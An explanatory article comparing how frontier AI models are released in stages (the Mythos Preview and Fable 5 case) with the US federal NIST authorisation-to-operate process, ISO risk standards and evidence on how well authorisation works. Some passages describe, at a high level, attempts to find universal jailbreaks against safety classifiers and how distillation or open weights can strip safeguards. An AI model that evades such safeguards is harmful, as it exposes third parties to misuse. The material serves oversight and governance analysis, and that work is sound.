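# Risk management frameworks for frontier AI model release decisions

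## What is decided when a frontier AI model is released?

Risk management frameworks are written procedures that an organisation uses to identify what could go wrong with a planned action, choose safeguards, and decide whether to proceed given the remaining risk. Governments have long applied them to their own computer systems. In US federal agencies, a named senior official must accept the remaining risk of an information system before anyone may operate it. Companies that build advanced AI models now face a similar decision about who may use a new model and under what restrictions, but their procedures for making it are much less settled.

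A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. One model can write software, summarise contracts, read images and help plan a laboratory experiment, and its developer does not fix the list of uses in advance. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. "Release" here means any step that widens access to the model, and developers usually take several.

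### From staff to everyone

A developer's own staff use a model first. At this stage the company knows each user by name, can record every request, and can alter the model or switch it off without asking anyone. Internal use can still have consequences outside the company. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company had spent the preceding weeks using the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Before the public heard of the model, Anthropic already had working ways to attack software that other people depended on.

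The next stage is release to selected partners. The developer keeps the weights, chooses the partners, and can revoke their access. But it sees less of how the model is used, because the partners' staff decide what to use it for and access may run through another company's machines. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the model also reached approved users through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications. How much the developer can observe in such cases depends partly on the terms it sets. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring all traffic on models of this class to be retained for 30 days, on other companies' platforms as well as its own.

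Anyone who accepts the terms of a public service can send requests to the model. The developer can still filter those requests, retrain the model or withdraw it, but it no longer knows much about who is asking or why. Withdrawal stops further use but does not remove code or instructions that users have already saved. Competitors can also copy some of the model's capability through distillation, in which they collect its answers in bulk and train their own model on them. Anthropic warns that the resulting model could lack the original's safeguards.

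Publishing the weights goes further than any of this, since anyone can download the model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. The developer can release an improved version, but it cannot see how people use the copies they already have, or change or recall those copies.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did so because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted defenders to have this ability before attackers did. One of the flaws, in the video software FFmpeg, had survived for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic had no plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped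 to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the restriction a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public version in under three months. The dangerous capability remained, since Anthropic said the model underneath Fable 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The difference was the safeguards, chiefly a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry,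 or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests.

On the same day, the existing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones in place. Three groups of people would then be using the same weights under three different sets of safeguards. Whether a release is safe therefore depends on the safeguards and the users as well as the model, and Anthropic had to judge them together.

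The published evidence for that judgement came from Anthropic and from testers working with it. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks. Nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers, so the result shows that they recognise undisguised requests but is little evidence of how well they would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

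Keeping control of the weights proved useful almost immediately. A notice dated June 12 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company was suspending access to both models following a government order. It later restored access. No developer could have done this with a model whose weights were already on other people's computers. The partner stage continued after the public stage began. In October, Anthropic expanded a separate programme for security professionals into three tiers of access and moved the original partners into one of them.

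### The vocabulary of risk

A bicycle locked outside a railway station is enough to fix the terms. The threat is a thief. The vulnerability is a cable lock that bolt cutters go through in seconds. Likelihood is the chance of a theft over some period, say one in five in a year, and impact is what the theft would cost, say £600. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest composite is the product:

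0.2 × £600 = £120 a year.

A control is a safeguard that lowers one of these numbers. If a steel lock cuts the chance of theft to one in twenty-five, the expected loss falls to £24 a year, which is the residual risk. The owner can accept it, share it by buying insurance, reduce it again with a second lock, or avoid it by leaving the bicycle at home. This choice is called risk treatment.

These terms apply reasonably well to Fable 5. The threat might be a criminal group that wants help breaking into a hospital's network, and the vulnerability might be a phrasing that the classifiers fail to recognise. The classifiers are controls, and the residual risk includes any jailbreaks that testers did not find.

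This calculation is harder to do for an AI model. A cyclist can look up how many bicycles disappear from the station each year, but nobody has a comparable count for a model that is a few weeks old. NIST lists the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail as one way AI differs from ordinary software, and cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. The cyclist who accepts the £24 is also risking his own bicycle, whereas if a developer accepts a model's residual risk, much of any loss would fall on people like the hospital's patients, who had no say in the decision.

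### Three frameworks that are easy to confuse

The NIST Risk Management Framework (NIST RMF), published as SP 800-37, is the procedure that federal agencies use for information systems. Its seven steps lead to an authorisation to operate, which is a formal decision that the remaining risk of running the system is acceptable. The authorisation has conditions and usually an end date. One person, the authorising official, makes this decision and is accountable for it.

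The NIST AI RMF, the 2023 publication that supplied the definition of risk above, comes from the same institute but is a separate framework, with no authorising official and no authorisation. People still confuse the names. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) shortens the AI framework to "RMF" throughout, as does the letter it describes. In that letter, bankers' and software companies' associations urged the US Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure while making changes to it, citing among its merits that it is voluntary and non-prescriptive. NIST's overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also describes it as intended for voluntary use and notes that version 1.0 is under revision.

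The AI RMF groups its advice under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture. Map covers setting out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and tracking. Manage covers using money and people to treat the risks found through the other functions. Organisations may pick the parts that suit them and, once Govern is in place, take the functions in any order.

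The framework addresses whether to deploy a system. Completing Map should give an organisation enough knowledge for an initial "go/no-go" decision. Under Measure, a system due for deployment should have a residual risk within the organisation's tolerance. The most direct provision, Manage 1.1, calls for a determination of "whether its development or deployment should proceed" but does not identify who makes it. NIST's *Manage*, the companion guidance, explains the determination as a formal weighing of a system's negative risks against its benefits, and also leaves the choice of decision-maker to the organisation. Under Govern, "executive leadership" takes responsibility for decisions about risk, which could mean one person or several. The framework does not require anyone to sign a decision to proceed, or set a date when that decision expires.

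NIST writes that where catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them sufficiently. But the organisation itself judges whether it has met that condition, and NIST declines to say how much risk is tolerable. People have not settled how much risk to tolerate from frontier models today, and NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in such cases.

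Manage 1.1 is also an awkward fit for a general-purpose model. Part of the determination is whether the system achieves its intended purposes, and the companion guidance is written for an organisation deciding whether AI is the right solution for a given business task. A bank choosing software to screen loan applications can answer that, but a developer that leaves the purposes open to millions of customers can answer only in very general terms. NIST acknowledges that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems. The definition of residual risk also varies slightly in the text. In one place it is the risk remaining after treatment, and in another it is the sum of all unmitigated risks. If a classifier reduces a danger by nine-tenths, what remains plainly counts as residual risk under the first definition but only arguably under the second.

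The last type of framework is the developer's own frontier safety framework. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. They are therefore much more specific about frontier models than the AI RMF is. But the company that must meet the conditions also writes them, whereas a federal agency under the NIST RMF cannot rewrite SP 800-37. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. On May 26, 2026, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying it wanted to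 track the danger more closely. Either change may have been sensible. Anthropic has also added some outside scrutiny through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Since April 2026, the Trust can request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approves the choice of reviewer.

The NIST RMF therefore has features that were not visible in the release of Fable 5, above all an identified person who accepts the risk on stated terms. NIST includes the RMF among the guidelines that apply to the security of AI systems, but says that frameworks from before 2023 could not deal with the risks of generative AI, or with models that people train or use outside an organisation's security controls. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a more recent NIST report, which says that incident-response procedures built for conventional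 software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The older practice was developed for systems with a fixed boundary and threats that had already been listed, so it may carry over only in part, and the question is which parts can inform the decision to release a frontier model.

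## How does an information system get its authorisation to operate?

US federal agencies must follow the NIST RMF for their information systems, and companies and state governments may adopt it voluntarily. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides the process into seven steps and 47 tasks, with a responsible person and an expected output for each task. NIST designed the framework to be technology-neutral, so an agency should be able to take a weapons system, a cloud service or a remote temperature sensor through the same steps and change only the controls. Whether that also holds for a frontier model depends on the assumptions behind the steps, which are easiest to see by following one ordinary system through them.

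Suppose a federal agency is building a system for benefits claims. Claimants will apply online and upload medical evidence, caseworkers will decide the claims, and the system will send payment instructions. The agency and its figures are invented, but the procedure is NIST's. The main participants are the system owner, who builds and manages the system; the control assessor, who tests its safeguards; and the authorising official, who decides whether it may run. Here, the authorising official is the deputy director in charge of benefit payments.

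| Step | Who leads | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Head of agency and senior risk, security and privacy officials; then the system owner and others | Assigned roles, risk management strategy, risk assessments, authorisation boundary |
| Categorise | System owner and information owners | System description and impact level |
| Select | System owner | Security and privacy plans, monitoring strategy |
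| Implement | System owner | Working controls, updated plans |
| Assess | Control assessor; system owner for the repairs | Assessment reports, plan of action and milestones |
| Authorise | Authorising official | Signed authorisation decision |
| Monitor | System owner, assessor and security and privacy officials | Updated plans and reports, continued or withdrawn authorisation |

After the first step, an agency may reorder or repeat steps, as teams that build software in short cycles often need to. But the last act before a system goes into operation is always the authorising official's explicit acceptance of its risk.

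### Preparing and rating the system

Preparation accounts for 18 of the 47 tasks, and seven of those concern the whole agency. The head of the agency sets a risk management strategy, which includes the agency's risk tolerance (how much risk or uncertainty it is willing to accept). Officials also list the common controls, which are safeguards that many systems inherit from one part of the agency, such as the guards and locks at a data centre. The other eleven tasks concern the claims system. The agency sets the system's authorisation boundary (the people, processes and technology that the authorisation will cover), lists the kinds of information the system will hold, assesses the risks and registers the system so that the rest of the agency knows it exists.

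To categorise the system, its owner and the owners of the information give each kind of information three ratings, for the harm that would result if the wrong people read it (confidentiality), if someone improperly altered it (integrity), and if people could not get at it when they needed it (availability). FIPS 199, a federal standard, defines the ratings as low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one.

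| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence and bank details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Payment instructions | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Published guidance for claimants | Low | Low | Low |
| Highest rating | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

A second standard, FIPS 200, sets the impact level of the whole system at the highest rating anywhere in the table. This rule, called the high-water mark, makes the claims system moderate-impact. If the agency had rated the confidentiality of medical evidence as high, that one rating would have made the whole system high-impact. The rule is cautious but coarse, so agencies that want finer distinctions can rank systems within a level, for instance as "low-moderate" or "high-moderate". National security systems keep three separate ratings instead of one.

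The authorising official approves the result. At this point the official can also limit how far the system owner may later cut back the controls.

All three ratings cover harm from information that leaks, changes or becomes unavailable, but not harm that an authorised user does with a properly working system, which is much of what worries people about frontier models. NIST recognises one such harm in its treatment of privacy. An agency can embarrass or stigmatise a claimant through a disclosure it was fully authorised to make, so systems that hold personal information need a separate privacy risk assessment.

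### From a baseline to the system's own controls

The impact level determines the starting set of controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) provides one security baseline for each level. The low baseline has 149 entries, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370, according to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*.

These totals include control enhancements, which strengthen a basic control, so the 287 entries cover fewer than 287 separate subjects. For example, according to the list in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, every system needs the basic control for managing user accounts. From the moderate level upwards, the agency must also meet an enhancement on disabling accounts, and at the high level it must also monitor accounts for unusual use.

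There is also a privacy baseline of 96 entries, which Ross and Pillitteri of NIST say applies to systems at every impact level. Some entries are on both lists, so the claims system starts with fewer than 383 entries (287 + 96).

The system owner then tailors this starting set. The data centre provides guards and locks, so the owner marks those controls as inherited and does not need to assess them again. The system has no wireless connections, so the owner removes the controls on wireless access. An old document scanner cannot support the required login method, so the owner puts it on an isolated network as a compensating control. Many controls also contain a blank for the agency to fill in, such as how soon to disable an account after its user leaves, which the agency sets at 24 hours. Finally, the risk assessment suggests that a dishonest caseworker could redirect payments, so the owner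 adds monitoring for unusual account use, even though the baseline requires it only for high-impact systems.

Tailoring can make a baseline stricter or more lenient. NIST lets each organisation decide how much written justification it wants for these choices, though it suggests that a high-impact system may need more. NIST also allows an agency to build a set of controls from the system's own requirements instead of starting from a baseline. It suggests this for highly specialised systems, such as weapons or medical devices, and for very limited ones, such as smart meters. The process therefore does not require a ready-made baseline for every new technology.

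The selected controls go into a security plan and a privacy plan, which the agency may combine. The plans must describe each control in enough detail for an engineer to build it and an assessor to test it. The authorising official approves the plans before implementation begins, and so agrees early to what will count as adequate protection. Otherwise, a system owner might discover after a year of work that the official had wanted something different.

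### What the assessor finds

During implementation, the owner's engineers put the controls in place and correct the plans wherever the finished system differs from the intended one. Assessment then tests whether each control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. The authorising official chooses the assessor and decides how independent they must be. NIST permits self-assessment in some cases, but counts an assessor as independent only if they have no conflict of interest in the system's development, operation or management.

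At the claims agency, the assessor compares the names of 40 people who recently left with the list of active accounts. Six accounts, all belonging to contractors, still work a month after their users left, despite the 24-hour rule. The software that disables accounts relies on the personnel database, which doesn't include contractors.

The assessor records this in the assessment report as a deficiency. The system owner disables the six accounts that afternoon, and the assessor checks them again and adds the new result to the report, leaving the original finding unchanged. An owner who disagrees with a finding can attach a response for the authorising official to read, but cannot change the finding itself.

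The missing link to the contractor records will take longer to fix, so the owner enters it in the plan of action and milestones. The plan gives the tasks, the resources they need, the dates, and a recommendation on whether to finish the work before or after authorisation.

| Item | Entry for the claims system |
|---|---|
| Deficiency | Contractors' accounts stay active after they leave |
| Planned repair | Connect the contractor records to the account software |
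| Temporary measure | A manual check of departures every week |
| Resources | One engineer for six weeks |
| Milestones | Design by March 15, testing by April 15, completion by April 30 |
| Recommended timing | After authorisation |

The assessor reports a second deficiency. In a test, the agency took 30 hours to restore the system from its backups, missing its target of 24.

### The five tasks of authorisation

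In task R-1, the system owner assembles the authorisation package, which contains the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the plan of action and milestones. The 2018 text also includes an executive summary, which NIST (2021) describes as optional in its FAQ on this step. The authorising official can ask for anything else that seems relevant, such as contingency plans or information about suppliers. Because the claims system holds personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package before the authorising official decides on the risk.

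In Task R-2, the risk determination, the authorising official studies the package, consults the agency's senior security and privacy officials, and asks the assessor or system owner about anything unclear. The official considers how important the system is to the agency's work, which other systems depend on it, and how much risk the agency tolerates. NIST notes that a risk can be quantified as impact times likelihood, as in the bicycle example, but it leaves the acceptable level to each organisation. In practice the determination is an informed judgement. Here, the official concludes that an angry former contractor could use a forgotten account to read medical files, and that the weekly check would leave such an account open for at most seven days.

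Task R-3 is the risk response. The official decides to mitigate the contractor problem, so the repair stays in the plan of action and milestones, and the assessor will test it when it is finished. The official accepts the slow recovery from backups because the agency pays claimants weekly and six extra hours would rarely delay a payment. NIST does not require a plan entry for an accepted deficiency, but the deficiency stays in the assessment report and the agency watches for changes that would make it more serious.

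Mitigating a risk after authorisation also means accepting some of it in the meantime. Until April 30, the weekly check will be the system's only protection against forgotten contractor accounts, and the official accepts that risk because the agency has promised a repair. How much protection the plan gives depends on whether the agency meets its deadlines.

In task R-4, the authorising official issues or denies an authorisation to operate. The same official, or another senior one, can also authorise common controls for other systems to inherit, or authorise the use of a system that another organisation runs. If the official denies authorisation, the agency cannot put a new system into operation and must stop all activity on one that is already running. The system owner then works with the official, or the official's representative, to revise the plan for correcting the deficiencies.

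In Task R-5, the authorising official reports the decision, and any weaknesses that pose a significant risk, to other senior officials so that they can see that risk alongside the agency's other risks. The agency may also record the decision in its register of systems. The report is unnecessary if the head of the agency makes the decision personally.

### Why only the authorising official can accept the risk

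An authorising official can delegate almost all of this work to a designated representative, who can coordinate the assessment, review the package and carry out much of the daily management of risk. The representative cannot make the authorisation decision or sign the document that records it. Contractors can carry out the other six steps for a federal agency, but NIST treats the acceptance of risk as an inherently governmental responsibility.

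One official signs the decision and is accountable for it, so the agency knows who considered the evidence and agreed to go ahead. Dozens of people may contribute to a system's security, and without a single signature each could reasonably say after a failure that someone else had made the important choice. When the official leaves the job, the successor must review the current authorisation package and, if the risk is acceptable, sign a new or updated decision. If the risk is not acceptable, the successor can start a new authorisation or impose new conditions.

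The official also needs enough power to act on the decision. NIST expects the person to oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work the system supports. Someone in that position can fund a repair or accept the consequences of a delay, which a junior security specialist could not.

The system owner cannot be the authorising official. This separation removes only part of the potential conflict of interest, although NIST says it eliminates it. The deputy director did not build the claims system but is responsible for benefit payments, and so may badly want it to open on time. This is why the assessor's independence matters. An official under pressure can still approve a weak system, but the package must include the assessor's unaltered findings.

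Like an AI developer, the official accepts a risk that falls partly on others. It affects individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as the agency. The NIST RMF makes a government official answerable for the decision to open the claims system, although it does not give claimants a vote.

Officials can share the responsibility through a joint authorisation, for instance when two agencies run a system together. They accept the risk collectively, and the authorisation lasts only as long as they continue to agree.

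### Conditions, end dates and monitoring

The signed decision for the claims system might authorise it for three years, on condition that staff check contractor departures every week and finish the repair by April 30. It might also list events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a data breach or a major software upgrade. The system owner must acknowledge and follow these terms, and the authorising official must keep verifying that the owner is following them.

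Conditions let an official approve less than the system owner asked for. Without them, the official would have to either refuse the claims system over six forgotten accounts or approve it with no way to make the owner fix them. The end date forces a new decision even if nobody has noticed a problem, because after three years both the system and the people trying to attack it will have changed. The official can bring the date forward at any time if concern about the system grows.

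NIST no longer recognises an "interim" authorisation to operate, but an official can authorise a short test in the live environment before all the controls are in place. NIST suggests limiting the test to as few users as possible, restricting its hours or functions, and recording and monitoring activity more closely. The partner stage of a frontier model release is similar, with fewer users and closer observation. Under the NIST RMF, though, the permission lapses on a stated date unless the official acts again.

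Once the system is in operation, the owner and the agency's security and privacy officials track changes to it and its surroundings, the assessor retests controls at set intervals, and the owner keeps the package up to date. If the monitoring programme is mature enough, the agency can replace the authorisation's end date with regular reviews, which is called ongoing authorisation. The authorising official can rescind an authorisation if the risk rises too far, if the owner breaks the conditions, or if the agency fails to maintain effective monitoring. Monitoring continues until the agency retires the system, which is a separate task.

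### Relying on another organisation's work

A full authorisation takes a lot of work, and agencies often use the same systems, so organisations can agree to accept each other's security assessments. This agreement, called reciprocity, saves them from repeating tests, but each organisation still has to make its own decision about the risk.

Suppose a veterans' agency wants to process its own claims on the benefits agency's system. Its authorising official can issue an authorisation to use. This requires an existing, valid authorisation to operate from a federal body or a provisional authorisation from FedRAMP, the government's programme for cloud services. The official reads the existing package and considers how old the results are, whether the veterans' agency will use the system in a different environment, and how sensitive its information is. If the package leaves gaps, the veterans' agency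 can ask for more controls or evidence, or add controls of its own. The official then accepts the risk to the veterans' agency's information, with the same responsibility as an official who issues an authorisation to operate.

A type authorisation covers many copies of one system. The benefits agency might design a standard kiosk for its 60 local offices, with the same hardware, software and settings in each, and describe them all in one package. The official responsible for developing the kiosk authorises the standard version. The official responsible for each office then issues an authorisation to use it there, after considering local matters such as who can enter the building at night. A facility authorisation can cover local controls like these once for every system in the building.

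Type authorisation is the part of the NIST RMF most like publishing a model's weights, because one decision covers many identical copies. But NIST considers it appropriate only where the copies run in a defined environment, and an official at each site must still accept the local risk. Open weights have no defined environment, and there is usually no official at each site to accept the risk.

### How ISO/IEC 27001 and 27005 treat risk

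Many companies follow international standards instead. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security across an organisation, and ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on assessing and treating the risks. ISO/IEC 27005 has the same four treatment options as the bicycle example, but calls reducing a risk "modifying" it and accepting a risk "retaining" it. The NIST RMF calls these "mitigation" and "acceptance", and mentions transferring a risk as well as sharing it.

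The claims agency could use any of these. For example, it could avoid one kind of fraud by not letting claimants change their bank details online, or share the financial cost of a breach through a contract with a supplier. The supplier may then reimburse the agency, but claimants whose medical histories were exposed would still have lost their privacy.

The NIST RMF and ISO/IEC 27001 differ in how an organisation chooses its controls. An agency using the NIST RMF usually starts with a baseline set of controls and adjusts it. A company using ISO/IEC 27001 starts with its own risks, works out which controls it needs, and then checks them against the standard's reference list to make sure it has not overlooked any. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls.

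The company records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them and whether the company has implemented them. The nearest equivalent for the claims system is the record of tailoring decisions in its security plan. The ISO document is stricter about omissions, since the company must justify leaving out any control on the reference list, whereas NIST lets the agency decide how much detail to give. Explaining omissions is useful for a new technology because it lets a reader tell a control that the company considered and rejected from one that it never thought about.

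ISO/IEC 27001 also requires "risk owners" to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, and different risks can have different owners. An outside auditor can then certify that the company's management system meets the standard. But the certificate does not mean that any one person considered all the remaining risks of a particular product and decided that it could go into use. The NIST RMF ends in that decision, which makes it the closer match for a decision to release an AI model.

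### The view across all systems

An authorising official who looks at only one system can make a sensible decision that still adds to an unreasonable total risk. Suppose an agency's claims, pension and payroll systems all use the same login service, which occasionally fails. Three authorising officials each conclude that a short interruption to their own system would be tolerable, but none of them considers that all three systems would stop at once.

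NIST warns that authorising officials may have a narrow view of the risks they are taking on for the whole organisation. The risk executive function exists to catch this. It can be one person, an office or a committee, and is led by a senior accountable official for risk management, who is either the head of the agency or someone the head appoints. The function gathers information on threats and weaknesses from every system, adds up the risks, and checks that different officials apply the agency's risk tolerance consistently. Risks from suppliers can also add up, because a component that poses an acceptable risk in one system can pose an unacceptable one when the whole agency depends on it.

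Authorising officials must consult the risk executive function, or the senior official who leads it, before making a final decision. In the example, the function could tell the deputy director that two other systems share the faulty login service, and the deputy director might then make a backup login method a condition of the authorisation. The function does not sign the authorisation, because only the authorising official can accept the system's risk. But if an event later raises the risk above the level the official accepted, the function can order a new authorisation review.

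## How well has authorisation worked for ordinary software?

Real authorisations often go less smoothly than the one for the invented claims system. They can take years, some reviews are superficial, and many systems run without a valid authorisation. Nobody seems to have measured whether the process makes systems more secure.

The most detailed recent study is Carroll's *Outpaced* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for figures on how long authorisation takes, overall or at each step, and found none. She relied instead on government documents, testimony to Congress, news reports and the experience of officials, programme managers and contractors. To show where problems arise, she follows an invented programme manager trying to supply the armed forces with a commercial drone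 swarm run by AI. This method can explain how delays happen, but not how common they are or how much time a given reform has saved. The study focuses on the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so its findings may apply less well to civilian agencies.

### Why it takes so long

The closest thing to a measurement in Carroll's study is a survey of 20 projects, in which timelines ran up to 36 months. An unnamed cybersecurity firm that carries out NIST RMF assessments ran the survey internally. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to an agency's portal. Unclear or inaccessible expectations were one reported cause of timelines over a year. The sample is small, and 36 months is the slowest case rather than a typical one.

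People disagree about when to start measuring how long an authorisation takes. A programme manager counts from the award of the contract, a contractor from the day the requirements become clear, and an authorising official from the day a complete package arrives. The same authorisation could take two years by the programme manager's count and two months by the official's.

Figures on cost are no better. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent questionnaires about the FedRAMP cloud programme to six agencies and 13 cloud providers for *Cloud Security* (2024). Agencies estimated that sponsoring one service cost from about $12,000 to $706,000, and providers estimated that obtaining an authorisation cost from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The providers' figures are not directly comparable, because one counted only the outside assessor's fee while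 another included its own staff and changes to its infrastructure.

Carroll attributes much of the delay to what officials are held accountable for. An authorising official who approves a system is answerable if hackers later break in, because their signature is on the decision, but if they ask for one more document, the programme bears the delay. The military officials Carroll describes also lack the budget responsibility that NIST intends for the role, so part of the problem may lie in how the Pentagon assigns the role rather than in the framework.

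Delay can also be a security risk, because a flaw stays open while its patch waits for review. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for authorisation. The account is one person's recollection from a podcast, and Carroll says only that the deaths may have been preventable.

Cloud providers, as well as officials, cause delays. Four of the six agencies told GAO that providers were not always ready when they applied, and some providers lacked complete documentation.

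### Shopping for an official

Before any of this can start, a programme has to find an official with the authority and the time to take it on, and there is no central directory of these officials. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials for different areas of work, and their procedures and paperwork differ. A system that monitors buildings on an air base might belong to the official for civil engineering, the official for security forces, or both. One programme faced a backlog of more than a year.

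Programmes therefore go "authorizing official shopping", approaching one official after another until somebody accepts. Carroll points out that this gives them a reason to seek out officials known for asking for less paperwork or assessing risk less strictly, though she does not estimate how often they do so. The practice is still a serious weakness because the NIST RMF relies on one accountable person's judgement, which is worth less if the applicant can choose that person.

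Even after finding an official, a programme may not know what it has to do. NIST's catalogue contains over 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. Individual officials often care most about a smaller set but rarely write it down. Some keep their forms on portals that require special credentials, and some blank templates carry restrictive markings. Carroll's account suggests that programmes and officials, who are meant to agree on a security plan early, often do so late or not at all. She recommends publishing the critical controls and the areas each official covers, and argues that a standard can be public without exposing how any particular system meets it.

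The official in Carroll's drone example insists on every control at the start, fearing that the programme will stop improving security once it is authorised. This is stricter than the claims example, where the official let one repair wait.

### How closely officials and assessors look

A long wait does not always end in a thorough review. According to Carroll, reviews range from a verbal approval over the phone to a physical audit. A good assessor has to understand the software, the likely attackers and the work that the system supports, and few people understand all three. Assessors have asked for irrelevant documents about physical hardware when the system ran in the cloud. Carroll expects AI to widen this gap in expertise, since examining a model's training data takes very different skills from completing an authorisation package.

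The official who reads the assessor's report may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. A complete package in a familiar format then substitutes for evidence that the system is secure. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater".

Reciprocity should relieve some of this pressure, but in the armed forces it often fails because officials want different controls, cannot search each other's records, and gain little from relying on a colleague's work. Programmes often give up and build a second package, re-uploading many of the same documents.

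The Pentagon's inspector general found the opposite problem. Its *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined five military systems that used commercial cloud services. All five authorising officials had relied on the services' existing authorisations without reviewing all the required documents, so they did not consider risks that the documents identified. The inspector general still lists as open its recommendation that the Air Force have its officials re-evaluate their decisions. Following NIST's procedure for reciprocity would avoid both problems, but authorising officials often lack the time and expertise to do so.

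### The case of GCC High

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, used internal records and interviews to reconstruct FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved the service for its own use in early 2020, and the service then went to FedRAMP for review. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data in transit between servers. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

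A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team managed to examine only two of the many services in Microsoft's GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised it anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft maintains that it provided comprehensive documentation, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted.

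FedRAMP approved GCC High largely because agencies were already using it. The rules had allowed them to adopt the service during the review, so refusing it at the end would have disrupted several of them. An AI developer that widens access to a model before it finishes testing could similarly find that withdrawing access would disrupt users.

Microsoft had also hired and paid the firms that assessed GCC High, as is normal under FedRAMP. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism in confidence if they were unwilling to put it in an official report. The rule against altering an assessor's findings does not help when the assessor leaves criticism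 out of the report.

The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is to give agencies the information they need to decide whether a service is secure enough, not to decide for them. The five officials in the Pentagon audit had assumed that FedRAMP's process and the Pentagon's own had already dealt with the risk.

### Systems that run without authorisation

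Some agencies run systems without authorisation. Jennifer Franks of GAO told Federal News Network that the State Department had 494 information systems and that only 44% of them had an authorisation to operate, leaving about 277 without one. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), the department also had 23,689 hardware systems past the end of their supported life, and some of its operating systems had passed that point more than 13 years earlier. As of June 2026, the department had made progress but had not shown that all its systems had valid authorisations. The department would find it hard to switch off more than half of its systems, even if the rules required it.

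Cloud services show the same pattern. In 2019, 15 of 24 agencies told GAO they did not always use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services, and one of them was using 90 services that had not gone through it. Nine agencies reported using such services in early fiscal year 2023. The two counts come from different reporting exercises, so the fall may not be a real improvement, and agencies may have authorised some of these services themselves. But the Energy Department's inspector general found cloud services in use there with no authorisation decision of any kind, according to FCW's *Watchdog dings Energy Dept over cloud security* (2023).

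### Are authorised systems more secure?

No published evidence appears to show that authorised systems suffer fewer breaches than unauthorised ones. Neither Carroll nor the auditors make the comparison, and a fair one would be difficult. Important systems probably get more careful reviews but also attract more attackers, and an agency that lets authorisations lapse may neglect security in other ways.

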